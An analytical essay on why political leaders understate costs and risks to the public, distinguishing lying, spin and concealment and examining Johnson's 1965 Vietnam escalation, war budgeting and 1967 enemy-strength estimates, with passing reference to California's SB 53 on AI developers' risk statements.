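# Why leaders understate risks to the public: historical cases and their bearing on AI policy

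## What counts as misstating a risk

Leaders who propose a war, a dam or a new technology usually know more about its likely cost and danger than the people who will pay for it or live beside it. Historians and political scientists have studied what these leaders tell the public, mostly about war. The same question now arises for the companies and governments that decide how fast to develop advanced artificial intelligence. Leaders can badly mislead the public about a danger without saying anything false, so whether they lied is a poor test. For example, a minister can truthfully announce only the first year's spending on a project and leave most listeners with the wrong idea of the total.

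### The evidence, the internal estimate and the public account

To judge whether a leader misstated a risk, we need to separate three quantities. The first is the figure a careful analyst would have reached from all the evidence available at the time. The second is the *internal estimate*, meaning what advisers had told the leader, or what the leader believed, about the cost or danger when the leader spoke. The third is what the public heard.

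Leaders make a *misstatement* about a risk when their public account differs enough from their internal estimate to leave the audience with a materially different picture. It is an *understatement* if it makes the cost or danger look smaller. A gap between the internal estimate and the evidence is an error rather than a misstatement.

Suppose the evidence supports a cost of 10 billion for a new railway. Officials tell the transport minister it will cost 6 billion, and she tells parliament 3 billion. When the railway ends up costing 10 billion, voters feel misled about the full 7 billion difference. But the minister understated the figure she was given by only 3 billion. The other 4 billion was an error in the officials' figure, which may have been an honest mistake.

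The gaps can also cancel out. If officials had wrongly told her 10 billion when the evidence supported 3, and she had announced 3 to get the railway approved, she would have misstated the cost even though the number she gave parliament was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example from a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre. A prisoner trying to mislead his interrogators tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, where the comrade turns out to be. The prisoner lied on the traditional definition, although what he said was true.

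The outcome alone does not establish whether someone misstated a risk. If a regulator puts the chance of an accident at one in a hundred and the accident happens, the estimate may still have been a good one.

A forecast can understate risk because of *optimism bias*, a sincere tendency to expect lower costs and better outcomes than experience warrants, or *strategic misrepresentation*, which is deliberately biasing a forecast to get a project or policy approved. Strategic misrepresentation can happen well below the leader, as when engineers deliberately lower a figure before it reaches the minister. The minister then repeats it in good faith, but parliament still receives a deliberately biased figure. Outsiders can find it impossible to tell such a forecast from a sincerely optimistic one.

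What advisers tell a leader can differ from what the leader believes, which complicates the definition of the internal estimate. A president's generals might ask for 500,000 troops. If she thinks generals always ask for too much, privately expects to need 200,000, and tells the country 200,000, she has not lied. But the country has not learned that the people responsible for the estimate put it at more than twice her figure, which most voters would want to know. It makes sense to call this an honest misstatement. In the extracts collected as *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, the philosopher Joseph Ellin likewise allows that deception "can be inadvertent". "Misstatement" describes the impression the audience received, and establishing the speaker's intention requires separate evidence.

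### Lying, spin and concealment

The standard vocabulary for deliberate deception in international relations comes from the political scientist John Mearsheimer's *Why Leaders Lie* (2011). He defines deception as purposely taking steps to keep others from knowing the full truth as one understands it, and divides it into lying, spinning and concealment.

Mearsheimer defines *lying* as telling others something one knows or suspects is untrue in the hope that they will believe it. *Spin* means stressing favourable facts and playing down unfavourable ones without stating a falsehood. In his courtroom illustration, the witness has sworn to tell the whole truth, while the lawyers on each side arrange the same facts to suit their clients, and everyone knows this is their job. *Concealment* means withholding information that would change the audience's judgement. His example is that, before the 2003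 invasion of Iraq, the Bush administration did not disclose what two captured al-Qaeda figures had told interrogators, which was that Osama bin Laden had considered seeking an alliance with Saddam Hussein and decided against it.

Mearsheimer defines lying more broadly than many philosophers do. He says a person lies when he uses true facts to imply something he knows is untrue. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lie requires a statement that the speaker believes is false. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, and the traditional definition doesn't count it as a lie.

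For historical cases, *lie* works better in its narrower sense of a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that others will believe it. A historian can compare a false statement with a memo that contradicts it, but has to argue that a true statement implied something false. A true statement meant to mislead is spin if the speaker played down an awkward fact, and concealment if the speaker left it out.

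The United States Studies Centre's *What lies beneath* raises the objection that spin and concealment are just subtler lies with the same result. It also notes Mearsheimer's concession that counting them as lies would make lying between governments relatively common, so his finding that governments seldom lie to each other depends partly on how he defined lying. The objection is strong from the audience's point of view, because voters misled about the cost of a war are no better off if their leader misled them with true sentences. That is a good reason to measure misstatement by what the audience was left believing, and to treat lying, spin and concealment as different ways of producing that belief.

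Leaders use spin and concealment more often than lies. Mearsheimer attributes this to the stigma of lying. "Nobody wants to be called a liar", he writes, even for a good cause. People expect a president to emphasize good economic numbers and leave out bad ones, but a flatly false statement about the economy could always be exposed and could do real political damage.

Lies, spin and concealment also differ in how easily they can be proved. Mearsheimer thinks lies are the hardest of the three for an audience to detect, because a skilled liar gives no sign that anything is missing. Listeners can discount obvious spin, seek out the other side's version, or ask about what a speaker has left out, if they know what to ask. Proving deception afterwards is a different problem from detecting it. American securities law shows why, since judges have had to decide exactly when silence misleads.

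*Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil containing close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule capping sulphur in ship fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were contracting for less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%. An investor sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a "pure omission" gives private investors no claim under the anti-fraud rule at issue, even where another regulation required the company to disclose. The investor has to identify a statement that the silence made misleading. In an example from the opinion quoted by SCOTUSblog, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents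 he had dessert, but not if he tells them nothing.

Spin is even harder to define. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an opinion is not misleading merely because the speaker omits a known fact that weighs against it. Reasonable investors don't expect every fact to support an opinion.

None of this law governs a president's speeches, but the same problem of proof arises. To show that a leader lied, one needs a false sentence and good evidence that he disbelieved it. To show concealment, one needs evidence that he had the missing fact, that it would have changed the audience's judgement, and that he either owed the audience the fact or had said something misleading without it. For the same reason, *exposure*, the public's discovery that a leader's account differed from the internal estimate, is often inconclusive,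 because defenders can point out that every sentence was accurate.

Rules against misleading statements can also make silence more attractive. California's SB 53 (2025) prohibits developers of the most powerful AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". A commenter in a forum discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* complained that the safest course for a company is therefore never to mention the subject. The law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, though they can still keep quiet in interviews.

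### Cost, probability, size and stakes

A leader can be accurate about one aspect of a policy and misleading about another. The most visible aspect is the money, troops or years the policy takes. Two less visible aspects are the probability that it does harm and the size of that harm.

It is easy to confuse a risk's probability with its size. A plant with a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and a plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 100,000 both have an expected death toll of 10 (probability multiplied by size). A minister who says an accident at the second plant is "extremely unlikely" is correct, but leaves out how many people it could kill, which is what people living nearby would most want to know. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk separates the two. It sets the size at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars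 of damage, from a single incident, and addresses likelihood by requiring that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

The remaining aspect is what is at stake if the policy fails, which a leader who wants the policy has reason to exaggerate. *Threat inflation* is making a danger look larger than the evidence supports in order to win backing for action against it. In its review of Mearsheimer's book, the Cato Institute stresses his thesis that democratic leaders are especially prone to it because they need public support for war. The standard is the evidence rather than the internal estimate, so a leader can inflate a threat even if he has partly convinced himself of what he says. The same speech may well overstate the danger abroad and understate the burden of dealing with it, so a single verdict on the speaker's honesty would lose most of the information.

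### Four invented cases

Suppose a health minister's advisers tell him that a chemical leak into a river is almost certainly harmless. He tells the public that, on the advice he has, the water is very probably safe, and two hundred people fall ill. He was wrong, but he did not misstate the risk, because he told the public what his advisers had told him. The U.S. Supreme Court made the same distinction in *Omnicare*. It explained that "the coffee is hot" expresses certainty and "I think the coffee is hot" does not, so a sincere opinion that turns out to be wrong is not an untrue statement of fact.

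Legislators have made similar allowances. The UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes to the Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026) describe a proposed crime of misleading the public intentionally or recklessly, but not accidentally, punishable by up to two years in prison. (The bill was still before the House of Lords in late November 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page.) SB 53 exempts good-faith statements only if they were also reasonable in the circumstances. The minister's wording matters too. If he had said "there is no risk", he would have misstated the probability by turning "almost certainly" into "certainly". Reading the briefing paper as it stood that morning, and any dissenting advice that had reached his office, would settle most of these questions.

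Suppose a finance minister announces 2 billion for a flood barrier but doesn't mention that the cabinet has already approved a second instalment of 3 billion for the following year. The 2 billion figure is true, but the internal estimate is 5 billion, so she has understated the cost by concealing part of it. Mearsheimer would call this a lie if she meant people to think 2 billion was the full cost. The case against her would be much weaker if the cabinet had approved the second instalment a week after the speech, or only as a contingency. It would be somewhat weaker if she had said "an initial 2 billion". An early draft of the speech with the 3 billion crossed out would be nearly conclusive evidence against her.

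A harder case is the head of a power company who learns that her engineers have finished a worrying report on a dam, tells her office not to send it up, and says a week later that she has seen nothing to suggest the dam is unsafe. Nobody has told her what the report contains, but she knows that it is worrying, and that knowledge is part of her internal estimate. Her listeners will also have assumed that she had looked for evidence. *Omnicare* applies here too, since an opinion can imply that the speaker made some inquiry, and such an opinion misleads by omission if she made none.

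The British notes define recklessness, for a related offence, as being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it, which describes her fairly well. The relevant evidence is the instruction to her office and whatever message first alerted her. It would also help to know whether she turned away this report in particular or never reads engineering reports. If the warning never reached her, she made an error, and the fault lies with how the company passes on bad news.

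In the last example, a defence minister knows during a military standoff that a fault has grounded half the country's fighter aircraft, but he says the air force is fully ready. He means to deceive the enemy, but he also deceives the voters. This is a misstatement and, on the narrow definition, a lie. A good reason may excuse him, but the voters are just as misinformed. The British bill allows a defence if the accused shows that the act was necessary for the proper work of an intelligence service, or of armed forces on active service.

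SB 53 takes a different approach, though it deals with AI developers' documents instead of speeches. A company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years, so readers at least learn that something is missing. The minister could similarly have declined to discuss readiness. Secrecy is less likely to have been his real reason if the enemy's satellites could already count the grounded aircraft, since his story would then have misled only the voters. The same is true if he kept up the story after the standoff ended, or withheld the truth from legislators he could have told in a closed session.

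## Vietnam, 1965–1967: troops, money and enemy strength

In the early 1960s the United States was propping up the government of South Vietnam against the Viet Cong, communist insurgents whom North Vietnam supplied and reinforced. American ground troops fought there from 1965 to 1973. More than 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese died in the war, and North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975. President Lyndon Johnson made the decisive commitment to the ground war in July 1965. Memos, meeting notes and taped phone calls survive from the same weeks as his public statements, so historians can compare what he knew with what he said.

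### What Johnson had heard by late July

On 7 June 1965 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, cabled Washington that the South Vietnamese army could not hold out without reinforcement. *In Retrospect* (McNamara and VanDeMark 1995) recounts that Westmoreland wanted 41,000 more combat troops immediately and another 52,000 later, for an American total of 175,000, as well as plans "to deploy even greater forces, if and when required". Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, writes that none of the thousands of cables he received in the job disturbed him more.

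The request was for 44 battalions, units of very roughly a thousand men, with 34 from the United States and ten from allied countries. The historian John Prados (2021) reports that Westmoreland told General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that he did not think 44 would be enough. When McNamara asked at the end of June what else he might need, Westmoreland suggested 24 more battalions, or about 100,000 men, and said he could not predict the final total.

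Johnson expected the generals to keep asking for more troops. In *The War Bells Have Rung*, a study of the White House tapes, Herring (2015) quotes him telling Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, that if the generals got 150,000 men they would have to have another 150,000, and then another. Johnson was grumbling rather than forecasting, but the total of 450,000 is close to the number of American troops in Vietnam two years later.

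A call with McNamara on 10 June supports a more charitable reading. A senator, most likely Robert Kennedy, had told McNamara that the president ought to explain on television how far the country was going to go. In the transcript, University of Virginia Press' *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 10 June 1965*, Johnson asks, "I can't do that, can I?" and McNamara agrees that he can't. Neither man knew how far they would go, so Johnson could not have told the public. He pointed out that they might go much further if the enemy killed a thousand Americans the next day than if it killed four. But McNamara added that they could say more about how many troops they had decided to have in Vietnam and what those troops would do.

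By 2 July Johnson was gloomier. *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965* (University of Virginia Press) transcribes a call in which he told McNamara that "we had no intention of committing this many ground troops" when the administration asked Congress for the Tonkin Gulf resolution. That resolution, passed in August 1964, authorised him to use force in Southeast Asia. Johnson expected the war to go badly and wondered whether they wanted to fight it "out on a limb by ourselves". McNamara advised him to call up the reserves and ask Congress for new authority. He thought the doubters in the Senate would agree if the administration told them plainly that it could not win with the forces it had.

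Johnson then sent McNamara to Saigon to talk to Westmoreland. According to a chronology in the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, McNamara learned by cable on 17 July that the president had approved the plan for 34 American battalions. Three days later he wrote Johnson a memorandum on what it would take. Vassar's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara's Memo to President Johnson* gives the main figures:

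- about 175,000 men in Vietnam in 1965
- perhaps 100,000 more in early 1966
- possibly further deployments after that, depending on events
- American combat deaths of around 500 a month by the end of 1965

The first two figures add up to 275,000 men by the end of 1966. McNamara thought the plan was likely to succeed and that the public would support it, though he warned that beating the enemy's large units might just drive the Viet Cong back to guerrilla warfare. This memo is the best guide to Johnson's internal estimate, because it came from the adviser he relied on most and because Westmoreland and the ambassador in Saigon had agreed to its recommendations. On 22 July Westmoreland turned the "perhaps" into a specific recommendation for 27 more battalions and 101,712 men.

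According to the State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, McNamara told Johnson on 21 July that by mid-1966 "we would have approximately 600,000 additional men". He appears to have meant the growth of the armed forces as a whole, not the number of troops needed in Vietnam, because he had just proposed calling up 235,000 reservists, whom regular soldiers would later replace. Johnson may have confused the two, since he later asked McNamara to explain why they had to risk "those 600,000 lives".

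At the same meeting George Ball, the under secretary of state and the war's main opponent in the administration, asked for candour. He said they couldn't let the country wake up one morning to heavy casualties, and added, "We need to be damn serious with the American public." In the notes, McNamara speaks next, about command arrangements.

Johnson had not yet arrived when Ball said this. That afternoon Ball told him that the United States could not win, and showed him a chart of how public support had fallen as casualties rose in the Korean War. Others were more hopeful. Wheeler put the chance of North Vietnam sending more men at 50-50, but thought larger enemy formations would be easier to destroy. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, did not expect great casualties unless China came in. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, rejected Ball's case for withdrawal but agreed with him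 that they should be candid, and said they needed to make clear that the war would not be quick.

The starkest warning came from Clark Clifford, who chaired the president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. At Camp David on Sunday 25 July, by Johnson's account in *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, Clifford argued against a ground war. Daniel Ellsberg, in *Learning from Past Disasters, Preventing Future Ones*, quotes him as saying, "If we lose fifty thousand men there, it will be catastrophic." Clifford spoke of five years, billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of men.

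Ellsberg, a Defense Department official in 1965 who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, reads a little too much into this when he treats it as an uncannily accurate prediction. The sentence is conditional, and fifty thousand may have been just a round, frightening number. In a later interview on the National Security Archive's website, Clifford remembered telling Johnson more firmly that he could picture losing more than 50,000 troops and still not winning, but people tend to remember their good forecasts as better than they were. Still, three days before he spoke to the country, Johnson had heard a trusted adviser describe the war at roughly the scale it eventually reached.

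### What Johnson told the country

Johnson announced his decision at a midday press conference on 28 July. According to the transcript in *The President's News Conference, East Room, The White House, 28 July 1965* (2011), he said he had ordered forces to Vietnam that would "raise our fighting strength from 75,000 to 125,000 men almost immediately". He added, "Additional forces will be needed later, and they will be sent as requested." Monthly draft calls would rise from 17,000 to 35,000. He had concluded that it was "not essential to order Reserve units into service now". Before taking questions, he announced a new head of the Voice of America and a nominee for the Supreme Court.

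Some of what Johnson said at the press conference was frank. He told his audience that "this is really war" and did not promise that it would be short. When a reporter asked whether Americans should be thinking about a war of five, six or seven years, he replied that they ought to understand "there is no quick solution". He declined to predict whether it would take "months or years or decades".

Another reporter asked whether the extra troops meant a change in the policy of relying mainly on the South Vietnamese for offensive operations and using Americans to guard their own installations and act as an emergency reserve. Johnson answered, "It does not imply any change in policy whatever."

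News coverage the next day focused mostly on the troop number. The Harvard Crimson's *Highlights of Johnson Speech* opened with the 50,000 additional men and mentioned newspaper speculation that even the starting figure of 75,000 was too low.

On 22 July Ellsberg (1965) had drafted a more candid announcement for McNamara, who never gave it. McNamara would have announced "combat and support troops totaling about 100,000" in the near future, which added to the 75,000 already there makes 175,000. He would also have announced a call-up of some reserve units and longer tours of duty. The draft was also clearer about the mission. American forces would be available for more active combat when Westmoreland and the South Vietnamese government agreed that they were needed, "as they surely will be".

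Ellsberg's draft left out the 100,000 men who might follow in early 1966 and the estimate of 500 deaths a month. In *I Wrote Bush's War Words in 1965* (2005), he described his task as rationalising a hopelessly stalemated war. The speech was written to sell the war, yet Johnson told the public even less than it would have.

The table sets the July 1965 figures beside the number of American troops actually in Vietnam at the end of each year.

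| End of year | McNamara's estimate, 20 July 1965 | Approved by 28 July 1965 | Announced on 28 July 1965 | Actual troops (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 175,000 | 34 US battalions, the basis of the 175,000 | 125,000 "almost immediately", more later | 184,000 |
| 1966 | 275,000 | Nothing beyond the 1965 plan | No figure | 385,000 |
| 1967 | More "possible", no figure | Nothing | No figure | 486,000 |
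| 1968 | No figure | Nothing | No figure | 536,000 |

The internal estimate for 1965 was nearly right, and the announced figure understated it by 50,000. For later years, most of the gap between the announced figure and actual troop levels came from error or uncertainty. McNamara's memo implied 110,000 fewer men at the end of 1966 than were in Vietnam, and it gave no figure for 1968. Critics who compare Johnson's 125,000 with the half a million troops there in 1968 are accusing him of hiding a total that McNamara had not given him.

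Johnson did know that the commitment had no ceiling. The Pentagon Papers' *Phase I in the Build-Up of U.S. Forces* says the chosen strategy had "no empirical limits", because the force it required depended on how North Vietnam responded. The officials involved expected a long war with more deployments to come. McNamara spent the next two years looking for a limit. In *Key Texts From Pentagon's Vietnam Study* he recommends levelling off at 470,000 troops, and by May 1967 Westmoreland was asking for another 200,000. To be candid in July 1965, Johnson would have had to say that the government planned on 175,000 men that year and perhaps 100,000 more early in 1966, and that nobody knew where the commitment would end. He gave the public a version of the last point but left out both numbers.

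### Lie, spin or concealment

Johnson's troop announcement concealed that he had already approved a plan to send more than the 125,000 men he announced. Every word of it may have been true, and because he said that more forces would be needed, nobody could reasonably have taken 125,000 for the final total. But a family with a son of draft age would have wanted to know that the government expected to have 175,000 men in Vietnam by Christmas, and even more to know about the projected 500 deaths a month. McNamara had said that nobody could predict casualties with confidence, but that was a better reason to give a range than to give no figure.

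Johnson's statement about the reserves was mostly spin. The decision to call them up was his, and he was entitled to think it unnecessary. But he also told the country that he had asked Westmoreland what he needed and that "We will meet his needs", without mentioning that McNamara had recommended a call-up or that Westmoreland had favoured a limited mobilisation. Listeners would naturally have assumed that the president and his military advisers agreed.

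Johnson's answer to a reporter on 28 July, that policy had not changed, is the one most likely to have been a lie. In a memo of 20 July, McNamara had proposed that American troops "take the offensive". Westmoreland had been free since June to use them anywhere in the country, and on 27 June had sent them deep into a Viet Cong base area. Herring recounts that on 22 July Johnson asked McNamara and the Joint Chiefs whether granting Westmoreland's requests would mean "we are in a new war".

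By saying that the July deployment did not change existing policy, Johnson confirmed the reporter's description of that policy as one of guarding bases, which he knew to be wrong. He had secretly widened the troops' mission in April. His defenders can reasonably reply that his answer was literally true, since the policy had arguably already changed before July. But he very likely wanted the reporter to believe that Americans would stay mainly on the defensive. The secret had partly come out in early June, when a State Department spokesman acknowledged the new mission, which made Johnson furious.

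### Why he did it

The most developed explanation comes from Francis Bator, Johnson's deputy national security adviser, who worked mainly on Europe. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices*, he argues that Johnson hid the scale of the war to protect the Great Society, his programme of domestic reform. In late July 1965 two of its main bills were close to passing. One created Medicare, which provides health insurance for older people, and the other protected black Americans' right to vote. Many more bills, on education, poverty and the cities, were at an earlier stage.

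Johnson had led the Senate and knew that 34 of its 100 members could block a bill by keeping debate going indefinitely. Bator counts 20 senators from the Deep South who wanted to stop civil rights legislation, plus 14 conservative Republicans who objected to paying for a war and social programmes at once. An open debate about the cost of the war could have united the two groups.

Several documents indicate that Johnson wanted to avoid a large funding request because it would endanger his domestic programme. A cable of 17 July reported his view that asking Congress for more than 300 to 400 million dollars before January would "kill domestic legislative program". Two days later Bundy wrote a memo listing five reasons not to request the full billion dollars needed for the first year. The third was that a large request would help the enemies of the president's domestic programme. Johnson crossed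 it out and told Bundy to rewrite the memo without it. In his notes of a National Security Council meeting on 27 July, Bundy wrote that the president had justified his choice "on international grounds" while "his unspoken object was to protect his legislative program".

Taxes raised the same problem. McNamara recommended a tax increase in a draft of his July report because he expected the war to cause inflation without one. According to the historian William Gibbons, Johnson told him to find the votes for it himself. Johnson predicted that Congress would reject the tax and that members would say during the debate, "You can't have guns and butter, and we're going to have guns." McNamara took the recommendation out.

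Bator's case is strong but not conclusive. He admits that he was fond of Johnson and has no decisive evidence. His explanation also flatters Johnson, since deceiving the country for the sake of Medicare sounds better than deceiving it to avoid criticism. Johnson did not become noticeably more candid after he signed Medicare into law on 30 July and the Voting Rights Act on 6 August, which is some evidence against the explanation. Bator can answer that much of the programme was still before Congress, and that in 1966 and 1967 Johnson also rejected his Treasury secretary's repeated advice to call a tax increase a "war tax". But the longer the secrecy lasted, the more likely it is that other motives helped sustain it, including Johnson's wish to avoid admitting what he had left out in 1965.

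Other accounts put more weight on the danger of a wider war. China had sent hundreds of thousands of troops into Korea in 1950, and Johnson did not want to provoke another intervention. Herring thinks the Great Society was central, but adds that Rusk's worry about alarming the Soviets and Chinese gave Johnson a rationale for acting quietly, and perhaps a further reason. The two motives are fairly compatible, since the Joint Chiefs wanted to go further than Johnson did, and a loud debate at home could have both strengthened the demand to invade the North and endangered his Great Society bills.

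Bator also defends the motive, if not the method. He thinks a president facing a close decision about war may properly consider how the decision would affect the voting rights of black Americans, and says, "We elect presidents to make some unmentionable tradeoffs." He has a point about the decision, but it is much less clear that his argument justifies hiding it from the people who would be drafted, since they had no chance to say whether they accepted the tradeoff.

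### Was candour dangerous abroad?

Johnson's official reason for keeping the escalation quiet was to avoid provoking Moscow and Beijing. If he had declared a national emergency, called up 235,000 reservists and asked for a war tax, they might have concluded that he meant to destroy North Vietnam and felt obliged to match him. This reason deserves serious consideration, because governments respond to how a decision is announced as well as to troop numbers, and a low-key announcement made it easier for the communist powers to stay out.

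Three things count against using this to excuse what he told the public. In his memo of 20 July, McNamara judged that the risk of war with China or the Soviet Union "can be kept small", even while recommending open mobilisation. He knew that Hanoi might misread the build-up, and at the next day's meeting he and Bundy discussed countering this by making it clear in public that the United States was not trying to take over the North. American intelligence officials had also consistently discounted the chance of open Chinese intervention, according to the Pentagon Papers.

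Second, North Vietnam was bound to notice another 100,000 Americans arriving at South Vietnamese ports, and the Viet Cong would be fighting them. Withholding the number could delay Hanoi's knowledge by weeks at most, so it mainly kept the information from American voters.

Johnson's fear of a wider war was probably sincere, as well as convenient, but it explains only some of what he did. It may justify his policy decision not to call up the reserves. It doesn't explain why he crossed the domestic reason out of Bundy's memo, or why he announced 125,000 men when he planned on 175,000, since the higher figure would have threatened China no more than the lower one.

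Bator argues that the secrecy also harmed military strategy, because a president who is hiding that he is taking the country to war can't argue openly with his general about how to fight it. Westmoreland wanted a war of attrition, in which American troops would hunt down enemy units faster than North Vietnam could replace them. Several of the army's most senior officers doubted that this would work and preferred to use small units to protect the villages where most people lived. Johnson was usually a formidable questioner, but Bator believes he never forced that debate. In Bundy's words, he was "engaged in bureaucratic bargaining over a number, not over a use". If Bator is right, understating the war to the public also made it harder for Johnson to find out whether his plan would succeed.

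### The war in the budget

At the press conference, Johnson said he would ask Congress for "a limited amount" at first and for more in January. He requested $1.7 billion in August 1965 and more than $12 billion the following January.

In January 1966, President Johnson sent Congress his budget for fiscal 1967 (July 1966 to June 1967). It put the extra cost of the war at about $10 billion, but the war cost about $20 billion that year.

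The figure was low largely because the Defense Department assumed, for budget purposes, that the fighting would end by 30 June 1967. This allowed it to leave out aircraft, ammunition and other supplies that it would have to order in 1966 for use after that date. McNamara told Congress about the assumption, and he had a respectable argument for it. During the Korean War the Pentagon had ordered large stocks that it turned out not to need, so he preferred to ask for money when the need was certain.

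The assumption did not match the government's own plans. *Decisions, Indecisions, Visions and Revisions* notes that by the end of 1965 there were plans to raise the force to 400,000 men in 1966. Westmoreland, who was among the optimists, had expected to defeat the enemy by the end of 1967 if he got the reinforcements he wanted, which was still six months after the end date assumed in the budget.

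This was spin, with some concealment. Congress knew about the assumption and could have challenged it, so nobody told an outright lie about the total. But most citizens saw a figure of $10 billion without the troop plans that made it implausible. Optimism bias doesn't explain this well, because the budget was more optimistic than the forecasts of the general running the war.

The understatement mattered because decisions about taxes relied on the budget. Johnson's chief economic adviser, Gardner Ackley, was already urging a tax increase in December 1965. Johnson did not ask for a general income tax surcharge until 1967, and Congress did not pass one until June 1968. By then consumer prices were rising at about 4 percent a year, up from less than 2 percent in 1965. Military spending was one cause, and it was the one McNamara had warned about in the recommendation he withdrew.

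Officials could estimate these costs well enough when writing to each other. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara (1967) wrote that Westmoreland's latest request for 200,000 men would add about 10 billion dollars to next year's defence budget. Meeting the request would also require the reserve call-up that Johnson had avoided in 1965.

### Counting the enemy in 1967

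A war of attrition succeeds only if the enemy army shrinks, so the estimate of enemy strength became one of the main measures of progress. In 1967 the military command in Saigon told reporters that the communists had about 299,000 people in South Vietnam. Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency, led by Sam Adams, estimated from captured documents that the total was closer to half a million.

Much of the disagreement was about whom to count. The Viet Cong's village militias, known as self-defence forces, were mostly part-time and often unarmed. The military argued that adding old men and teenagers to a count of soldiers was misleading. The CIA's analysts replied that the militias laid mines and booby traps, which caused a substantial share of American casualties, and that earlier official totals had included them. Both positions were reasonable, and a careful estimate could have listed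 the militias separately.

The military command was also thinking about the press, as its correspondence shows. In August 1967 General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, cabled Washington that including the militias would raise the estimate of enemy strength to between 420,000 and 431,000. He noted that the command had been "projecting an image of success" in recent months. If the higher number came out, he wrote, no explanation would stop reporters from drawing "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion".

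The CIA gave way in September. In November, the formal intelligence estimate put the enemy's military force at 223,000 to 248,000. It listed political organisers separately and described the militias without giving a number. A reader who compared this with the earlier 299,000 would have thought the enemy was shrinking, although much of the difference came from the change in categories.

Abrams may well have believed that the militias did not belong in the count, and if so, the lower figure was not a lie. But even if that definition was defensible, he was concealing information. He knew that the command's estimate of the militias had risen enough to change the public's picture of the war, and he wanted to keep the larger total from reporters for that reason.

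At the end of January 1968, the communists attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive, and many Americans stopped believing official reports of progress. Figures on enemy strength reached the press within weeks. In *Vietnam*, Ellsberg recalls that the Pentagon's chief security investigator named him as the source in a memo to the FBI that March. He says the inquiry lapsed because of a misunderstanding between agencies.

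The argument over intent was still going in 1982, when a CBS documentary accused Westmoreland's command of conspiring to suppress the higher numbers. Westmoreland sued for libel, and some of his former intelligence officers testified against him at the trial. He dropped the case in February 1985, days before the jury was due to consider it.

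## Why a leader gains from understating a cost

In July 1965 Lyndon Johnson had bills to pass within weeks, while any penalty for his account of the war was months or years away. Leaders who want support for an expensive policy are often in the same position, with an early reward for understating the cost and a late, uncertain penalty.

### When understating pays

Suppose a leader wants approval for a policy and knows that it will cost more than the public thinks. Understating the cost pays when

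(*u* − *c*) × *V* > *q* × *F* × *d*ᵗ

On the left, *u* is the chance of approval if the leader understates the cost, *c* is the chance if she is candid, and *V* is what approval is worth to her. On the right, *q* is the probability of exposure and *F* is the penalty if she is exposed. The discount factor *d* is how much a penalty one year away matters to her compared with the same penalty today, and *t* is the number of years until exposure.

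Suppose understating the cost raises the chance of approval from 0.4 to 0.8, and approval is worth 100 to the leader. She then gains 40 on average. There is a 0.5 probability that she is exposed four years later, in which case she would lose 60. With a yearly discount factor of 0.8, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 60 × 0.8⁴, or about 12, so misleading the public leaves her about 28 ahead.

The table varies the probability and timing of exposure and leaves everything else alone.

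| Exposure | Expected penalty | Does understating pay, given a gain of 40? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% likely, after four years | 12 | Yes |
| Certain, after four years | 25 | Yes |
| 50% likely, immediate | 30 | Yes |
| Certain and immediate | 60 | No |

In this example, with the penalty at 60, making exposure either certain or faster is not enough on its own to deter the leader. Certain exposure would have to come within about 22 months. If exposure stays 50% likely and four years away, the penalty would have to rise to more than 195.

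The gain depends on the difference between *u* and *c*, so a leader has little reason to understate the cost of a policy that would pass or fail either way. The temptation is greatest when the decision is close and revealing the true cost would defeat the policy. *V* is the policy's value to the leader, who may care about re-election, a place in history or an unrelated bill, so it can be high even when the policy is worth very little to the people who bear its cost.

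The inequality leaves out some reasons for candour. Many people dislike lying even when they would gain from it, and voters who have heard an honest warning may be more patient when the costs arrive. The inequality also treats the penalty as fixed, when it probably depends on how the policy turns out. That dependence is central to *Deceit on the Road to War* (Schuessler 2015), which argues that presidents who deceive the public about a war take a calculated risk that they will win it, and expect voters to forgive them afterwards.

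Suppose the leader in the example thinks her policy has a 70% chance of success, and that the penalty for exposure after a success would be only 10. The average penalty falls from 60 to 25, and the expected penalty, after discounting, falls from 12 to 5. Optimism bias therefore makes deceit more tempting, because a leader who is sincerely overconfident about the war will also be overconfident about getting away with what she said to start it. Schuessler suspects that overconfidence and deceit go together. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of his book, *Deceit on the Road to War*, quotes his conclusion that to fool others, these leaders "needed to deceive themselves, at least in some measure".

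### Why a sceptical public does not solve the problem

Voters know that leaders have reasons to understate the cost of their plans. If most voters respond by doubling every official figure, they will overestimate the cost whenever a minister is honest. A minister who announces the true cost then loses as much support as if it were twice as high, which gives her a reason to understate it too.

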